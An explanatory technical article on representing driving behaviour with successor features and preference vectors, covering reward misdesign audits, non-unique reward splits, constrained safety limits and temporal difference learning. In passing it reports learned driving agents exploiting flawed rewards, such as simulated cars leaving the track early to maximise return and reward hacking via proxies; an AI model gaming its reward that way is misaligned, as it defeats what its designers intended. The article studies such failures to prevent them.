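# Successor features and preference vectors for representing driving behaviour without an explicit reward function

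## Why driving is hard to describe with a reward function

Successor features represent behaviour by its expected consequences. They come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. For a driver, the consequences might include the speed held, the lane changes made and the gaps kept over the next stretch of road. A preference vector gives each consequence a weight for how much it matters to the driver. Multiplying each consequence by its weight and adding the results gives the value of an action to that driver. Researchers can estimate both the features and the weights from recordings of people driving, so nobody has to write a formula for good driving in advance.

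Such a model still has a reward, but it is implicit in the consequences and the weights, and a person may have chosen some of these components. People use this approach because of problems with the usual one, in which an engineer writes the reward by hand.

### The basic concepts on one stretch of motorway

A car is doing 90 km/h behind a lorry, and the overtaking lane is free. The state, s, consists of the car's speed, the gap to the lorry and the positions of other vehicles at that moment. The action, a, is what the car does next, such as staying in lane or moving out. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The reward is a number attached to each step, and the aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

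Most methods count later rewards for less. They multiply each further step into the future by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, which gives the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car earns 0.5 for each step behind a lorry and 1 for each step at full speed, with a one-time penalty of 0.3 for moving out. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying behind the lorry for good is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Moving out earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a total of 9.2 after discounting. These totals are action values, written Q(s,a), which give the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Here the policy is to keep to whichever lane the car is in. With γ = 0.3, staying is worth more than moving out (0.71 against 0.63), because the penalty is immediate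 and the higher rewards that follow now carry less weight.

A learning car does not know these values at the start. Temporal difference learning estimates them from experience, one step at a time. In the version that Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give as the standard example, the learner compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

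δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

It then shifts the estimate by a fraction of δ. If the estimate for moving out was 8, and the car then received a reward of 0.2 and reached a state worth 10, δ would be 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1.2, and a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the estimate to 8.12.

People do not always take the best action, so models of human drivers often use a Boltzmann policy, which chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. If moving out has a value of 9.2 and not moving out has a value of 5, the driver moves out about 98.5% of the time. If moving out is better by only 1, this falls to about 73%. An observer can also use how often a driver moves out to estimate the difference between the two values for that driver.

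A recorded driving demonstration is a sequence of states and actions, with no rewards. Behavioural cloning learns directly from these recordings, using supervised learning to predict the driver's action from the state. Its known weakness is covariate shift. Small errors carry the car into situations missing from the recordings, where its predictions have no basis, and the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. That reward function can then be used to train a policy.

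Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) compared behavioural cloning with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on recorded traffic from 11 locations in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*. Their IRL method trains a second network to tell recorded driving from simulated driving and uses its output as the reward. After ten simulated seconds, the two models were about equally far from the real trajectories (errors of 14.35 m for cloning and 13.63 m for IRL), but 10.61% of the cloned cars had collided, compared with 0.65% of the IRL cars. Part of that gap may exist because only the IRL policy was trained in the simulator. The learned reward also needed manual adjustment. At first it was negative on average, so the simulated cars left the track immediately because ending the drive early gave the highest return. The team added a constant of 5 to the reward at every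 step to prevent this.

### Competing aims and weights without a basis

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. These aims conflict. A stationary car must move off to make progress, but doing so raises the risk of a collision. A penalty on hard braking makes the ride smoother but also penalises an emergency stop.

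Most of the rewards in the review add the terms up without weighting them, which gives safety no priority over progress. Others use hand-tuned weights, but Abouelazm and colleagues find no intuitive guideline for choosing them. As a result, a car facing a stationary obstacle may get a higher return by driving into it than by waiting, if the small penalties for lack of progress add up to more than the penalty for a crash.

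A single set of weights may also be wrong in principle. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, point out that human drivers change their objectives to suit the circumstances, while most driving reward functions are a fixed linear combination of factors.

### What an audit of published rewards found

The most detailed evidence comes from Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They examined 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 and reconstructed ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers involved. They applied eight sanity checks:

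| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a manner of driving as well as for outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless |
| Preference order | People agree that one drive is better, but the other earns the higher return |
| Risk tolerance | Driving still out-earns staying parked at a crash rate that people would not accept |
| Learnable loopholes | A trained car behaves badly in a way that earns it reward |
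| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the trained car performs well |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the full reward, the discount factor, the step length or the conditions for ending a drive |

Failing any of the upper four means that the reward has a fault. Failing any of the lower four is a warning.

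Shaping means adding reward for behaviour that usually accompanies success, to guide the learner long before it reaches a destination. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly did this, for instance with a bonus for overtaking or penalties for changing lanes, leaving the lane centre or turning the wheel. These terms encourage habits that are usually sensible but wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty on lane changes also penalises a car that moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. In one racing game, the developers reported that their cars missed the best line partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track.

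Potential-based shaping is one safe way to shape a reward. It adds F(s) − γF(s′) to the reward at each step, where F is any function of the state and s′ is the next state. Over an unending drive, the added terms cancel except for F of the starting state, which no action can change, so the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none of them separated it from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

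For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking place. They could calculate returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. The reward function that came with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, shows how this happens. It adds 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained, and it deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for leaving the lane entirely. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes at the halfway point at 60 km/h scores 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501, while the parked car scores 0. The weight on damage would have to be about 25 million times larger for the two to tie.

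A safe arrival earns 1003 under the same reward, so a car that can reliably get there still does best by driving safely. The faulty ordering matters when safe arrival is uncertain, which is the case that the risk check covers. It looks for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked earn the same:

G(parked) = p·G(arrival) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

One reward for crossing an intersection, which passed the preference check, gives −1 for staying put, 0.8 for a safe crossing and −10.1 for a crash. Crossing and staying put have the same expected return when the probability of a safe crossing is 0.835, or about five safe crossings per crash. If a crossing is roughly 20 metres, a car that crashes every 0.11 km matches the return of not moving. Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, the break-even point is 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk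 16- or 17-year-old American driver crashes about 2,000 times less often than that.

These figures depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, ignore discounting, and include the racing game, to which road safety standards do not apply. The gaps are too wide for moderate changes in the assumptions to close. Discounting would not fix the CARLA reward either, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than the reward for earlier progress.

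One practical reason to keep collision penalties small is that an agent penalised heavily for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but propose other remedies, such as starting from a competent policy or gradually raising the collision penalty to its true value during training.

Eight research groups described how they chose the weights in their reward functions, and all eight had tuned a linear reward by trial and error until the trained car performed satisfactorily. Weights found this way suit the learning algorithm, training time and scenarios used during tuning, and nobody knows what they do elsewhere. A principled choice is hard because the terms come in different units, and there is no agreed way to convert between fines, minutes and passenger discomfort. Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit, and note that the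 US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

Even with correct weights, the designer still has to choose the terms. If the reward for progress is the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though passengers would prefer one to the other. Adding terms up may also be a mistake when success requires both reaching the destination and avoiding a collision. Successor features have this last problem too, because they also build the reward as a weighted sum.

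### What "without an explicit reward function" can mean

The phrase covers three arrangements, which differ in how much a person still supplies.

In the most modest approach, an engineer chooses the features, such as speed, headway and lane changes, and an algorithm infers their weights from demonstrations. Knox and colleagues describe this as the traditional form of reward learning. It removes the need to tune the weights by hand, but the learned reward cannot reflect anything a driver cares about that the engineer left out.

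An algorithm can also infer the features and the weights together. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) does this with demonstrations from several drivers, learning a shared set of cumulants (quantities measured at a single step) and a separate preference vector for each driver. A person still fixes the number of cumulants and the discount factor, labels which driver produced which recording, and assumes that each driver follows a Boltzmann policy. The product of the cumulants and a driver's preference vector is an explicit reward for that driver. Learned rewards are hard to verify because there is no obvious way to grade one without already knowing the true reward, although the sanity checks above offer a partial test.

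The remaining approach estimates no weights. The learner imitates the demonstrator's behaviour without inferring what the demonstrator values. Behavioural cloning is the simplest case. Other methods match the longer-run consequences of the behaviour, using a measure of closeness that a person chooses. Without a preference vector, there is no direct way to make the same driver act with more urgency.

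### From the successor representation to demonstrations

The representation began with Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993), which argued that a learner should represent two states similarly if similar states follow them. His successor representation describes each state by how often, with discounting, every other state will follow it under a fixed policy. Temporal difference learning can estimate these figures just as it estimates values. The description doesn't include reward, so it remains usable if the reward changes but the policy stays the same. Keeping a count for every possible state is unworkable on a real road because speeds and gaps vary continuously. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016; formally published in 2017) replaced the counts with discounted sums of features, which suit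 continuous states and can be approximated by a neural network. The paper acknowledged that the same decomposition had appeared earlier under other names and that a similar one was already in use in IRL. Its agents still received rewards and could fit the feature weights to them. Filos and colleagues (2021) studied a car surrounded by human drivers whose destinations and preferences it does not know. They inferred the features and weights from the drivers' observed behaviour, without access to the drivers' rewards, although the ego-agent, the learning vehicle itself, still had its own reward.

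## Splitting a one-step reward into cumulants and preferences

The reward for a single step is the dot product of two lists of numbers:

R(s,a) = Φ(s,a)ᵀw = Φ₁(s,a)w₁ + Φ₂(s,a)w₂ + … + Φ_d(s,a)w_d

Φ(s,a) contains the d cumulants, such as the distance covered or whether the car changes lane. The preference vector w contains one weight per cumulant, positive if the driver wants it and negative if the driver avoids it. The superscript T denotes the transpose of Φ(s,a), so the product multiplies each cumulant by its weight and adds the results into one number.

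Each driver has their own w, but all drivers share Φ, because pulling out in front of a van is the same event whoever does it. So recordings of many drivers can contribute to a single estimate of Φ, and each further driver adds only d new numbers. Barreto and colleagues compare this to a manufacturer whose production line stays the same while prices change, where a new price list is a new w. They also use w to represent changes in one individual's preferences, such as water becoming more appealing with thirst. Similarly, a driver may have a different w when late for a train than on a Sunday outing.

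The car behind the lorry is again the example, with three cumulants (progress, lane change and closeness to other cars) and a hurried driver whose invented weights are w = (1, −1, −2).

| Action | Progress | Lane change | Closeness | One-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Pull out | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 − 1 − 0.6 = −1.0 |

Over a single step, staying scores higher than pulling out, even for a driver in a hurry. Progress is the same in both rows because the car has had no time to speed up, so increasing the weight on progress cannot make pulling out the better choice. The hurried driver pulls out to go faster later, and that benefit appears only when the cumulants are summed over time.

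Filos and colleagues interpret the direction of w as the driver's goal and its length as how greedily the driver pursues that goal. With a difference of 1.4 between the two rewards, a Boltzmann driver that looked only one step ahead would stay about 80% of the time. Doubling every weight would keep the goal the same but raise that figure to 94%.

### State, action or whole transition

Researchers define cumulants on different inputs, and the choice limits which preferences the weights can express. In their review, Carvalho and colleagues define cumulants as a function of the state alone, Φ(s). This is enough to represent speed, lane position and the gap ahead, but not a lane change, unless the state also records the car's previous lane. Without that record, Φ(s) cannot distinguish a car that has just entered the overtaking lane from one that has been there for ten minutes. A penalty on being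 in that lane would express a different preference from a penalty on changing lanes.

Adding the action to the features, as Filos and colleagues do, lets them represent lane changes, hard braking and use of the indicator. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) makes the same change to an older design with state-only features by giving the network both the state and an encoding of the chosen action.

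Barreto and colleagues define cumulants over the whole transition, Φ(s,a,s′), including the next state. This suits events that the driver does not control alone, such as another car having to brake. If pulling out forces someone to brake one time in ten, the transition cumulant is 1 or 0 depending on what happened, and its average for that state and action is 0.1. Using the average instead gives the same expected reward, because the reward is linear in the cumulants. However, the average hides some information, since a 10% chance of an emergency stop and a certain but slight slowdown could both average 0.1.

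### Many splits for one reward

Even a reward that is known exactly at every step does not determine Φ and w. Let A be any invertible matrix, which here means any way of mixing the cumulants that can be undone. Replace Φ with AΦ and w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Then:

(AΦ)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀw) = ΦᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = Φᵀw

The simplest case is a change of units. If closeness is measured on a scale with numbers ten times as large, its weight shrinks to a tenth. Mixing has stranger effects. Suppose the third cumulant becomes closeness plus lane change, and the other two stay as they were:

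A = [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 1 1]

The cumulants for pulling out are now (0.6, 1, 1.3), and the hurried driver's weights become (1, 1, −2). The reward is 0.6 + 1 − 2.6 = −1.0, as before, and the reward for staying is still 0.4. But the weight on lane changes has gone from −1 to +1, so a driver who dislikes changing lanes now appears to enjoy it.

Comparing drivers on the same cumulants does not avoid the problem. Suppose a second driver has the weights (1, −0.5, −0.5). Before mixing, the hurried driver dislikes lane changes more than the second driver (−1 against −0.5). After mixing, the hurried driver's weight is 1 and the second driver's is 0, so the order has reversed, although neither driver's reward has changed at any step.

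Calling a learned weight "this driver's caution" therefore makes sense only after somebody has fixed what the cumulants measure. With a hand-written list of cumulants, a weight of −2 on closeness has a definite meaning in the units of that list. With learned cumulants, somebody has to work out what each one tracks before naming its weight. More recordings do not help, because different splits of the same reward into cumulants and weights predict the same behaviour.

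Even in a fixed list, the meaning of a weight depends on the other items. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both cover damage to the car itself, so neither weight alone gives the full penalty for that damage.

Some methods narrow the choice by penalising some splits more than others. Filos and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes small weights towards zero. They found that this made their algorithm less sensitive to the number of cumulants but had little effect on overall performance. A sparse split may not be the one a person would choose. If only half of the lane-change cumulant goes into the third entry, the hurried driver's weights become (1, 0, −2). Their absolute sum is 3 instead of 4, so the penalty is lower for a split in which lane changes seem not to matter to this driver.

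Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) deliberately apply a mixing matrix in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They "whiten" a set of known features so that the new features are uncorrelated and share one scale, which makes the weights easier to calculate. A whitened feature can combine speed and headway, so its weight has to be converted back to the original features before anyone reads it as concern about headway.

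### What a weighted sum cannot express

Barreto and colleagues argue that the formula is not restrictive, even though it only allows adding, because they assume nothing about Φ. One of the cumulants could be the reward itself, with a weight of 1. Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*.

The reply is correct, but it covers a case in which the split isn't useful. If a cumulant is one driver's reward, it encodes that driver's preferences, even though all drivers are supposed to share the cumulants, and an unrelated driver would need another one. The split is useful when a short list of cumulants serves many drivers, but a short list also limits which preferences can be represented.

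A driver who minds closeness three times as much in the rain might have a weight on closeness of −2 on a dry road and −6 on a wet one. No single weight gives both. Adding rain as a separate cumulant doesn't help, because it lowers the reward by the same amount at every gap and so doesn't change which gap the driver prefers. If rain is 1 when it is raining and 0 otherwise, both weights can be represented by adding the product of closeness and rain as a cumulant with a weight of −4. At a closeness of 0.3, the reward from these terms is then −0.6 in the dry and −0.6 − 1.2 = −1.8 in the wet. The reward is still linear in the weights, but no longer linear in the quantities the car measures.

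Thresholds can be handled in a similar way. Grimm and colleagues divide each feature into bins and use one cumulant per bin, equal to 1 when the feature falls inside it and 0 otherwise. Separate weights for gaps of under one second, one to two seconds and over two seconds can represent a driver who doesn't care how far a gap exceeds two seconds. Such additions lengthen the list of cumulants. Ten cumulants have 45 possible pairs, and every additional weight has to be estimated from the same recordings.

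Another fix is to let the weights vary with the situation. Carvalho and colleagues describe the Option Keyboard, in which a function produces a new preference vector for each state. It could give closeness a weight of −2 on a dry road and −6 on a wet one. The driver's preferences are then encoded in that function, which is harder to learn and interpret than a fixed list of weights. The method also applies the current weights to the whole predicted future, even if the rain is about to stop.

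If nobody repairs the list, the damage depends on how far the true reward lies from the nearest weighted sum. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, derived a bound on the value that an agent loses when it reuses old policies for such a reward. One term in the bound is:

2/(1 − γ) × (largest one-step error in the reward)

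They conclude that performance should degrade gracefully as the error grows. For driving, though, the guarantee can be very weak. Suppose closeness runs from 0 to 1 and a compromise weight of −4 replaces both −2 and −6. The reward is then wrong by up to 2 per step, and with γ = 0.9 this term is 40. A driver who made full progress forever, with a weight of 1, would collect only 10. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the bound does not guarantee this.

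In experiments, Liu and colleagues trained policies to perform well under the worst reward that correlates with an imperfect proxy for the true one. One version allowed any function as the worst reward, and the other allowed only weighted sums of known features. In their traffic simulation, the proxy used speed, acceleration and headway, while the true reward used commute time instead of speed. The weighted-sum version did best when the test rewards used the features it had been given. Its advantage shrank when the test rewards used the true features, some of which were missing from training, while the unrestricted version's performance fell very little.

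### Safety as a weight or as a limit

A weighted sum allows any outcome, including a crash, to be traded off against others. Suppose the hurried driver has a fourth cumulant for collisions, with a weight of −1,000, and an overtaking manoeuvre is worth 2 in extra progress. The driver gains from the manoeuvre as long as it adds less than 2/1,000, or 0.2 percentage points, to the chance of a crash. A weight of −1,000,000 lowers the threshold to two in a million. Any finite weight leaves a threshold above zero, so enough extra speed can always outweigh some risk of a collision.

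Combining risk with other outcomes in a weighted sum is defensible, because every moving car accepts some risk. Knox and colleagues criticise shaping but accept trade-offs between outcomes that people really care about, because these can make a drive better overall. They argue that a correctly weighted fuel cost would have a negligible effect on collisions, because avoiding a collision is worth so much more. On this view the problem is bad weights, and their audit found many of these in published rewards. Inferring the weights from recordings does not obviously solve this, because ordinary traffic contains few crashes to learn from, and a reckless driver's true preferences are a poor guide to how much risk a car should take.

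The alternative is to take safety out of the sum and set a limit on it:

maximise E[Σ γᵗR(s_t,a_t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗC(s_t,a_t)] ≤ b

C measures unwanted events, b is the limit on its expected total, and E is the average over possible drives. The weights in R can then represent one driver's preferences, while C and b apply to every driver. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, applied this form to transfer existing policies to new tasks. In simulation, their agents visited unsafe states less often than agents trained with competing methods.

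Girstl and colleagues apply the idea to a single set of shared features. Their method, SafeDSR, learns one set of weights for reward and another for cost, w_c. The same successor features Ψ, multiplied by each set in turn, give the expected future reward Q and the expected future cost K. The agent then picks the action with the highest value of:

Q(s,a) − λ(K(s,a) − b)

The multiplier λ is the current price of cost, and the algorithm adjusts it after every episode:

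λ ← max(0, λ + α(C_episode − b))

Here C_episode is the cost incurred during that episode. With a step size α of 0.1 and a budget of 5, an episode with a cost of 9 raises λ from 2 to 2.4, and one with a cost of 3 lowers it from 2 to 1.8. If closeness is the only cost, the hurried driver acts as though the weights were (1, −1, −λ). The constrained agent therefore still uses a weighted sum at any moment, but a person chooses the limit and the algorithm searches for the weight that meets it.

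Successor features suit this search because the agent uses λ only to choose actions. In Girstl and colleagues' comparison method, λ is part of the reward the network learns from, so the network has to relearn the values after a large change in λ.

Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR on a simulated agent that walks through rooms to a goal and may take at most 5 steps inside marked cells. With one room, two established methods did better, reaching the goal within this limit more than 80% of the time at the end of training, compared with about 70% for SafeDSR. Only SafeDSR exceeded 60% with two rooms, and only SafeDSR exceeded 30% with three. The comparison favours SafeDSR somewhat, because the researchers tuned it for the task and ran the established methods on default settings.

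They also changed the shape of the marked area after training. Relearning only the reward and cost weights was enough for the agent to begin avoiding the new area. A car would need the same ability to handle new roadworks. Adaptation generally worked better if the features had been trained beforehand on random observations from the whole map, because an agent that has always avoided an area has no good features for it.

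This setup is far from a road test, since the state is a two-dimensional position and the agent has four actions. The limit also applies to an average, so individual drives can exceed it, and λ rises only after the agent has gone over it. A real car could meet a collision budget of zero only by staying parked, so somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept. But the budget can be stated in a unit that regulators recognise. Knox and colleagues note that California requires a report of each collision involving a self-driving car, and that people sometimes use these reports to calculate miles per collision.

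### Where the cumulants come from

According to Carvalho and colleagues, most work uses hand-designed cumulants, although learned ones may be better. The main options divide the work between people and algorithms in different ways:

| Source of Φ | What a person supplies | What the algorithm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | A formula for each cumulant | Only the weights |
| Reconstruction | The number of cumulants and the network design | Cumulants that preserve the observation |
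| Known rewards | Several tasks with reward signals | Cumulants that reproduce those rewards |
| Demonstrations | The number of cumulants and a label for each driver | Cumulants and weights together |

Hand-written cumulants are the easiest to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest commute time, speed, acceleration and headway for traffic control. Knox and colleagues list many more factors that matter in driving, including fuel, vehicle wear, obeying the law and effects on people outside the car. A short list, such as six quantities for motorway driving, leaves out most of these.

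Reconstruction trains one network to compress an observation into a few numbers and a second network to rebuild the observation from them. The numbers become the cumulants. This requires no list of features, but the numbers may summarise a scene well and still omit what matters to a driver, such as a brake light that takes up very little of a camera image. Carvalho and colleagues add that such features may not have a linear relationship with the reward. Girstl and colleagues address this by training jointly to predict the reward, predict the cost, and rebuild the state and action. Their agent therefore needs reward and cost signals, which driving recordings lack.

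Grimm and colleagues also start without rewards. They look for features that can vary independently, divide each into bins and train one policy to reach each bin. Once a reward is given, linear regression finds the weights. With three features of ten bins each, 30 policies guarantee solutions to at least 11³ = 1,331 tasks, if the agent can control each feature without disturbing the others. Driving doesn't meet that condition, because speeding up also shortens the gap to the car ahead. The guarantee also excludes tasks whose steps must follow a particular order, such as signalling before moving out.

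If several rewards are known, an algorithm can search for cumulants whose weighted sums reproduce all of them. In 2018, Barreto and colleagues found a shortcut using the same algebra that explains why the split is not unique. Stacking the weights of the known tasks into a matrix W gives their rewards as r = WΦ. If the tasks are varied enough, this equation can be inverted to recover Φ from r, so any reward that is a weighted sum of Φ is also a weighted sum of r. The known rewards can therefore serve as the cumulants, and each successor feature becomes an ordinary action value for one of the known tasks.

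For driving, one could start with rewards for a few contrasting styles and describe a new driver as a blend of them. Someone would first have to write those rewards, and would face the difficulties that Knox and colleagues documented. Learning the cumulants from demonstrations avoids that step, but the algorithm must then infer both the cumulants and the preferences from behaviour alone.

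## Adding up cumulants over time

Over a single step, the hurried driver does better to stay behind the lorry, because the drawbacks of pulling out are immediate and the extra speed comes later. Much of driving involves accepting a small loss now for a later gain. For example, a driver who lifts off the accelerator well before a red light gives up a little progress for a gentler stop several seconds later.

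Successor features deal with the delay by adding up each cumulant separately over everything that follows an action:

Ψ^π(s,a) = E[Φ(s₀,a₀) + γΦ(s₁,a₁) + γ²Φ(s₂,a₂) + …], where s₀ = s and a₀ = a

E is the average over the ways the drive could unfold if the driver takes action a now and follows the policy π afterwards. Ψ has one entry per cumulant. For the car behind the lorry, the entries are the expected discounted totals of progress, lane changes and closeness.

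Filos and colleagues use this definition, which starts the sum at the current step. Murphy, like Carvalho and colleagues, starts it with the features of the next state. The difference matters when a cumulant describes an action, such as a lane change, because a sum that starts one step later leaves out the action itself.

### The lorry again, with a future

Each manoeuvre can be treated as a policy. One policy always stays behind the lorry, with cumulants of (0.6, 0, 0.1) at every step. The other pulls out, with cumulants of (0.6, 1, 0.3), and then stays in the free lane, with (1, 0, 0) at every later step. With γ = 0.9, a constant cumulant adds up to ten times its value per step, so staying gives Ψ = (6, 0, 1). Overtaking gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 for progress, and the lane change and the closeness occur only once, so Ψ = (9.6, 1, 0.3).

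The hurried driver has the weights (1, −1, −2). A calm driver strongly dislikes changing lanes but shares the other weights, and so has (1, −6, −2).

| γ | Manoeuvre | Ψ | Value to the hurried driver | Value to the calm driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Stay | (6, 0, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | Overtake | (9.6, 1, 0.3) | 8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Stay | (1.2, 0, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | Overtake | (1.6, 1, 0.3) | 0 | −5 |

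With γ = 0.9, the hurried driver overtakes and the calm driver stays in lane. If γ is lowered to 0.5, the hurried driver also stays in lane, even with the same preferences, because future speed is weighted too little to outweigh the lane change.

The hurried driver switches from staying to overtaking at γ = 0.7, and the calm driver at about 0.914. With γ = 0.95 even the calm driver overtakes (13 against 8). So someone who sees a car stay behind a lorry can't tell whether its driver dislikes changing lanes or looks only a moment ahead.

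### Moving the weights out of the sum

The values in the table come from multiplying Ψ by w. This works because the reward at every step uses the same weights:

Q^π(s,a) = E[Σ γᵗR(s_t,a_t)]
= E[Σ γᵗΦ(s_t,a_t)ᵀw]
= E[Σ γᵗΦ(s_t,a_t)]ᵀw
= Ψ^π(s,a)ᵀw

The first line is the definition of an action value, and the second replaces each reward with its cumulants and weights. The third line moves w outside the sum and the average, and the remaining factor is the definition of Ψ.

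The third line holds only if w is the same at every step and in every possible future. If w changed with the rain, it could not be taken outside the average, which is another reason to represent rain in the cumulants instead.

Once Ψ is available for a manoeuvre, computing its value to another driver takes one multiplication per cumulant and no further learning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this zero-shot policy evaluation. It evaluates an existing way of driving under new preferences, but does not find the best way of driving under them.

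### Learning the sum one step at a time

Nobody can record an endless drive, and waiting for even a long one to finish would make learning slow. The sum has a structure that avoids this. All terms after the first contain at least one factor of γ. Taking that factor out leaves the same kind of sum, starting from the next state s′ and the next action a′:

Ψ^π(s,a) = Φ(s,a) + γE[Ψ^π(s′,a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for successor features. For the overtaking car, it gives (0.6, 1, 0.3) + 0.9 × (10, 0, 0) = (9.6, 1, 0.3). Each cumulant has its own copy of the equation, in which it takes the place of the reward in an ordinary value function. Barreto and colleagues conclude that, in principle, any reinforcement learning method can compute Ψ.

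Temporal difference learning updates Ψ much as it updates ordinary values, with the observed cumulants in place of the reward:

Ψ(s,a) ← Ψ(s,a) + α[Φ(s,a) + γΨ(s′,a′) − Ψ(s,a)]

Suppose the estimate for pulling out is (8, 1, 0.5). The car pulls out, observes (0.6, 1, 0.3) and reaches a situation with an estimate of (9, 0, 0.2). The target, Φ(s,a) + γΨ(s′,a′), is (8.7, 1, 0.48), and the error is (0.7, 0, −0.02). With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate becomes (8.07, 1, 0.498).

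The update for ordinary values uses the best next action. Ψ gives each action a list of numbers, and choosing the best list requires weights, so the update for Ψ uses the action that the policy takes next. Driving recordings contain this action, so an algorithm can learn a driver's Ψ from a recording without rewards or weights, provided someone has already defined the cumulants, the step length and the discount factor.

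A neural network can learn Ψ when there are too many situations to list. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the usual training loss, which is the squared length of the error above. A frozen copy of the network supplies the estimate for the next step, so that the target doesn't shift every time the network is updated. Choosing an action requires only the product Ψᵀw, so the paper proposes training the network to predict that single number instead.

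This shortcut has a drawback for describing drivers. If the network overstates both progress and lane changes by 1, the errors cancel for the hurried driver, whose weights are 1 on progress and −1 on lane changes, but they lower the calm driver's value by 5. Filos and colleagues train their ego-agent with both losses, one on the product and one on the separate entries.

Another difficulty is that pooling recordings of many drivers mixes their behaviour. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025), temporal difference learning on pooled recordings gives the successor representation of a mixture of the demonstrators, which behaves like an imaginary driver who may act like a different demonstrator at every state. If a hurried driver and a calm one pass through the same situation, the estimate for the hurried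 driver's approach includes some of what the calm driver did afterwards. Lawson and colleagues want this mixing because it lets a robot join the start of one demonstration to the end of another. A model of individual driving styles has to avoid it, for instance by labelling each recording with its driver and learning a separate Ψ for each driver.

### What the discount factor does

Without discounting, an endless drive has an infinite total for any cumulant that keeps occurring. Staying and overtaking would both bring infinite progress, so comparing their totals would be meaningless. With a discount factor γ below 1, a cumulant that never exceeds 1 has a total of at most 1/(1 − γ).

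Discounting can also be interpreted as a chance of stopping. Suppose that after every step the drive ends with probability 1 − γ. The probability of reaching step t is then γᵗ, so an undiscounted sum up to the random end has the same average as the discounted sum. Equivalently, (1 − γ)Ψ is the average of the cumulants when the drive stops. For overtaking with γ = 0.9 this is (0.96, 0.1, 0.03), so on average the car is making nearly full progress when the drive stops, and it has a one in ten chance of stopping during the lane change. Lawson and colleagues use this interpretation to train their network, which predicts the situation at a later step drawn at random with these stopping probabilities.

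The average length of such a drive is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is called the effective horizon. In the lorry example, summing over ten steps without discounting gives (6, 0, 1) for staying and (9.6, 1, 0.3) for overtaking, the same as the endless sums with γ = 0.9. The match is exact because the cumulants stay constant after the first step. In general, discounting reduces the weight of later steps gradually, so with γ = 0.9 the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight and the first thirty carry 96%.

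Multiplying the horizon by the length of a step converts it into seconds:

| γ | Step length | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 s | 1 s |
| 0.99 | 0.1 s | 10 s |
| 0.9 | 1 s | 10 s |

A discount factor is therefore of little use in describing a driver unless the step length is also given. A one-second horizon covers a reaction to brake lights but not the benefit of an overtaking manoeuvre that takes ten seconds.

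Changing the step length requires adjusting both γ and the cumulants. When steps shorten from 1 s to 0.1 s, γ has to rise from 0.9 to its tenth root, about 0.9895, to keep the same horizon in seconds. Full speed has to count as 0.1 per step instead of 1, because the car covers a tenth of the distance, while a lane change still counts as 1. If the engineer keeps recording full speed as 1 per step, progress gains about ten times as much influence relative to lane changes, and the hurried driver becomes far more hurried without any change in w.

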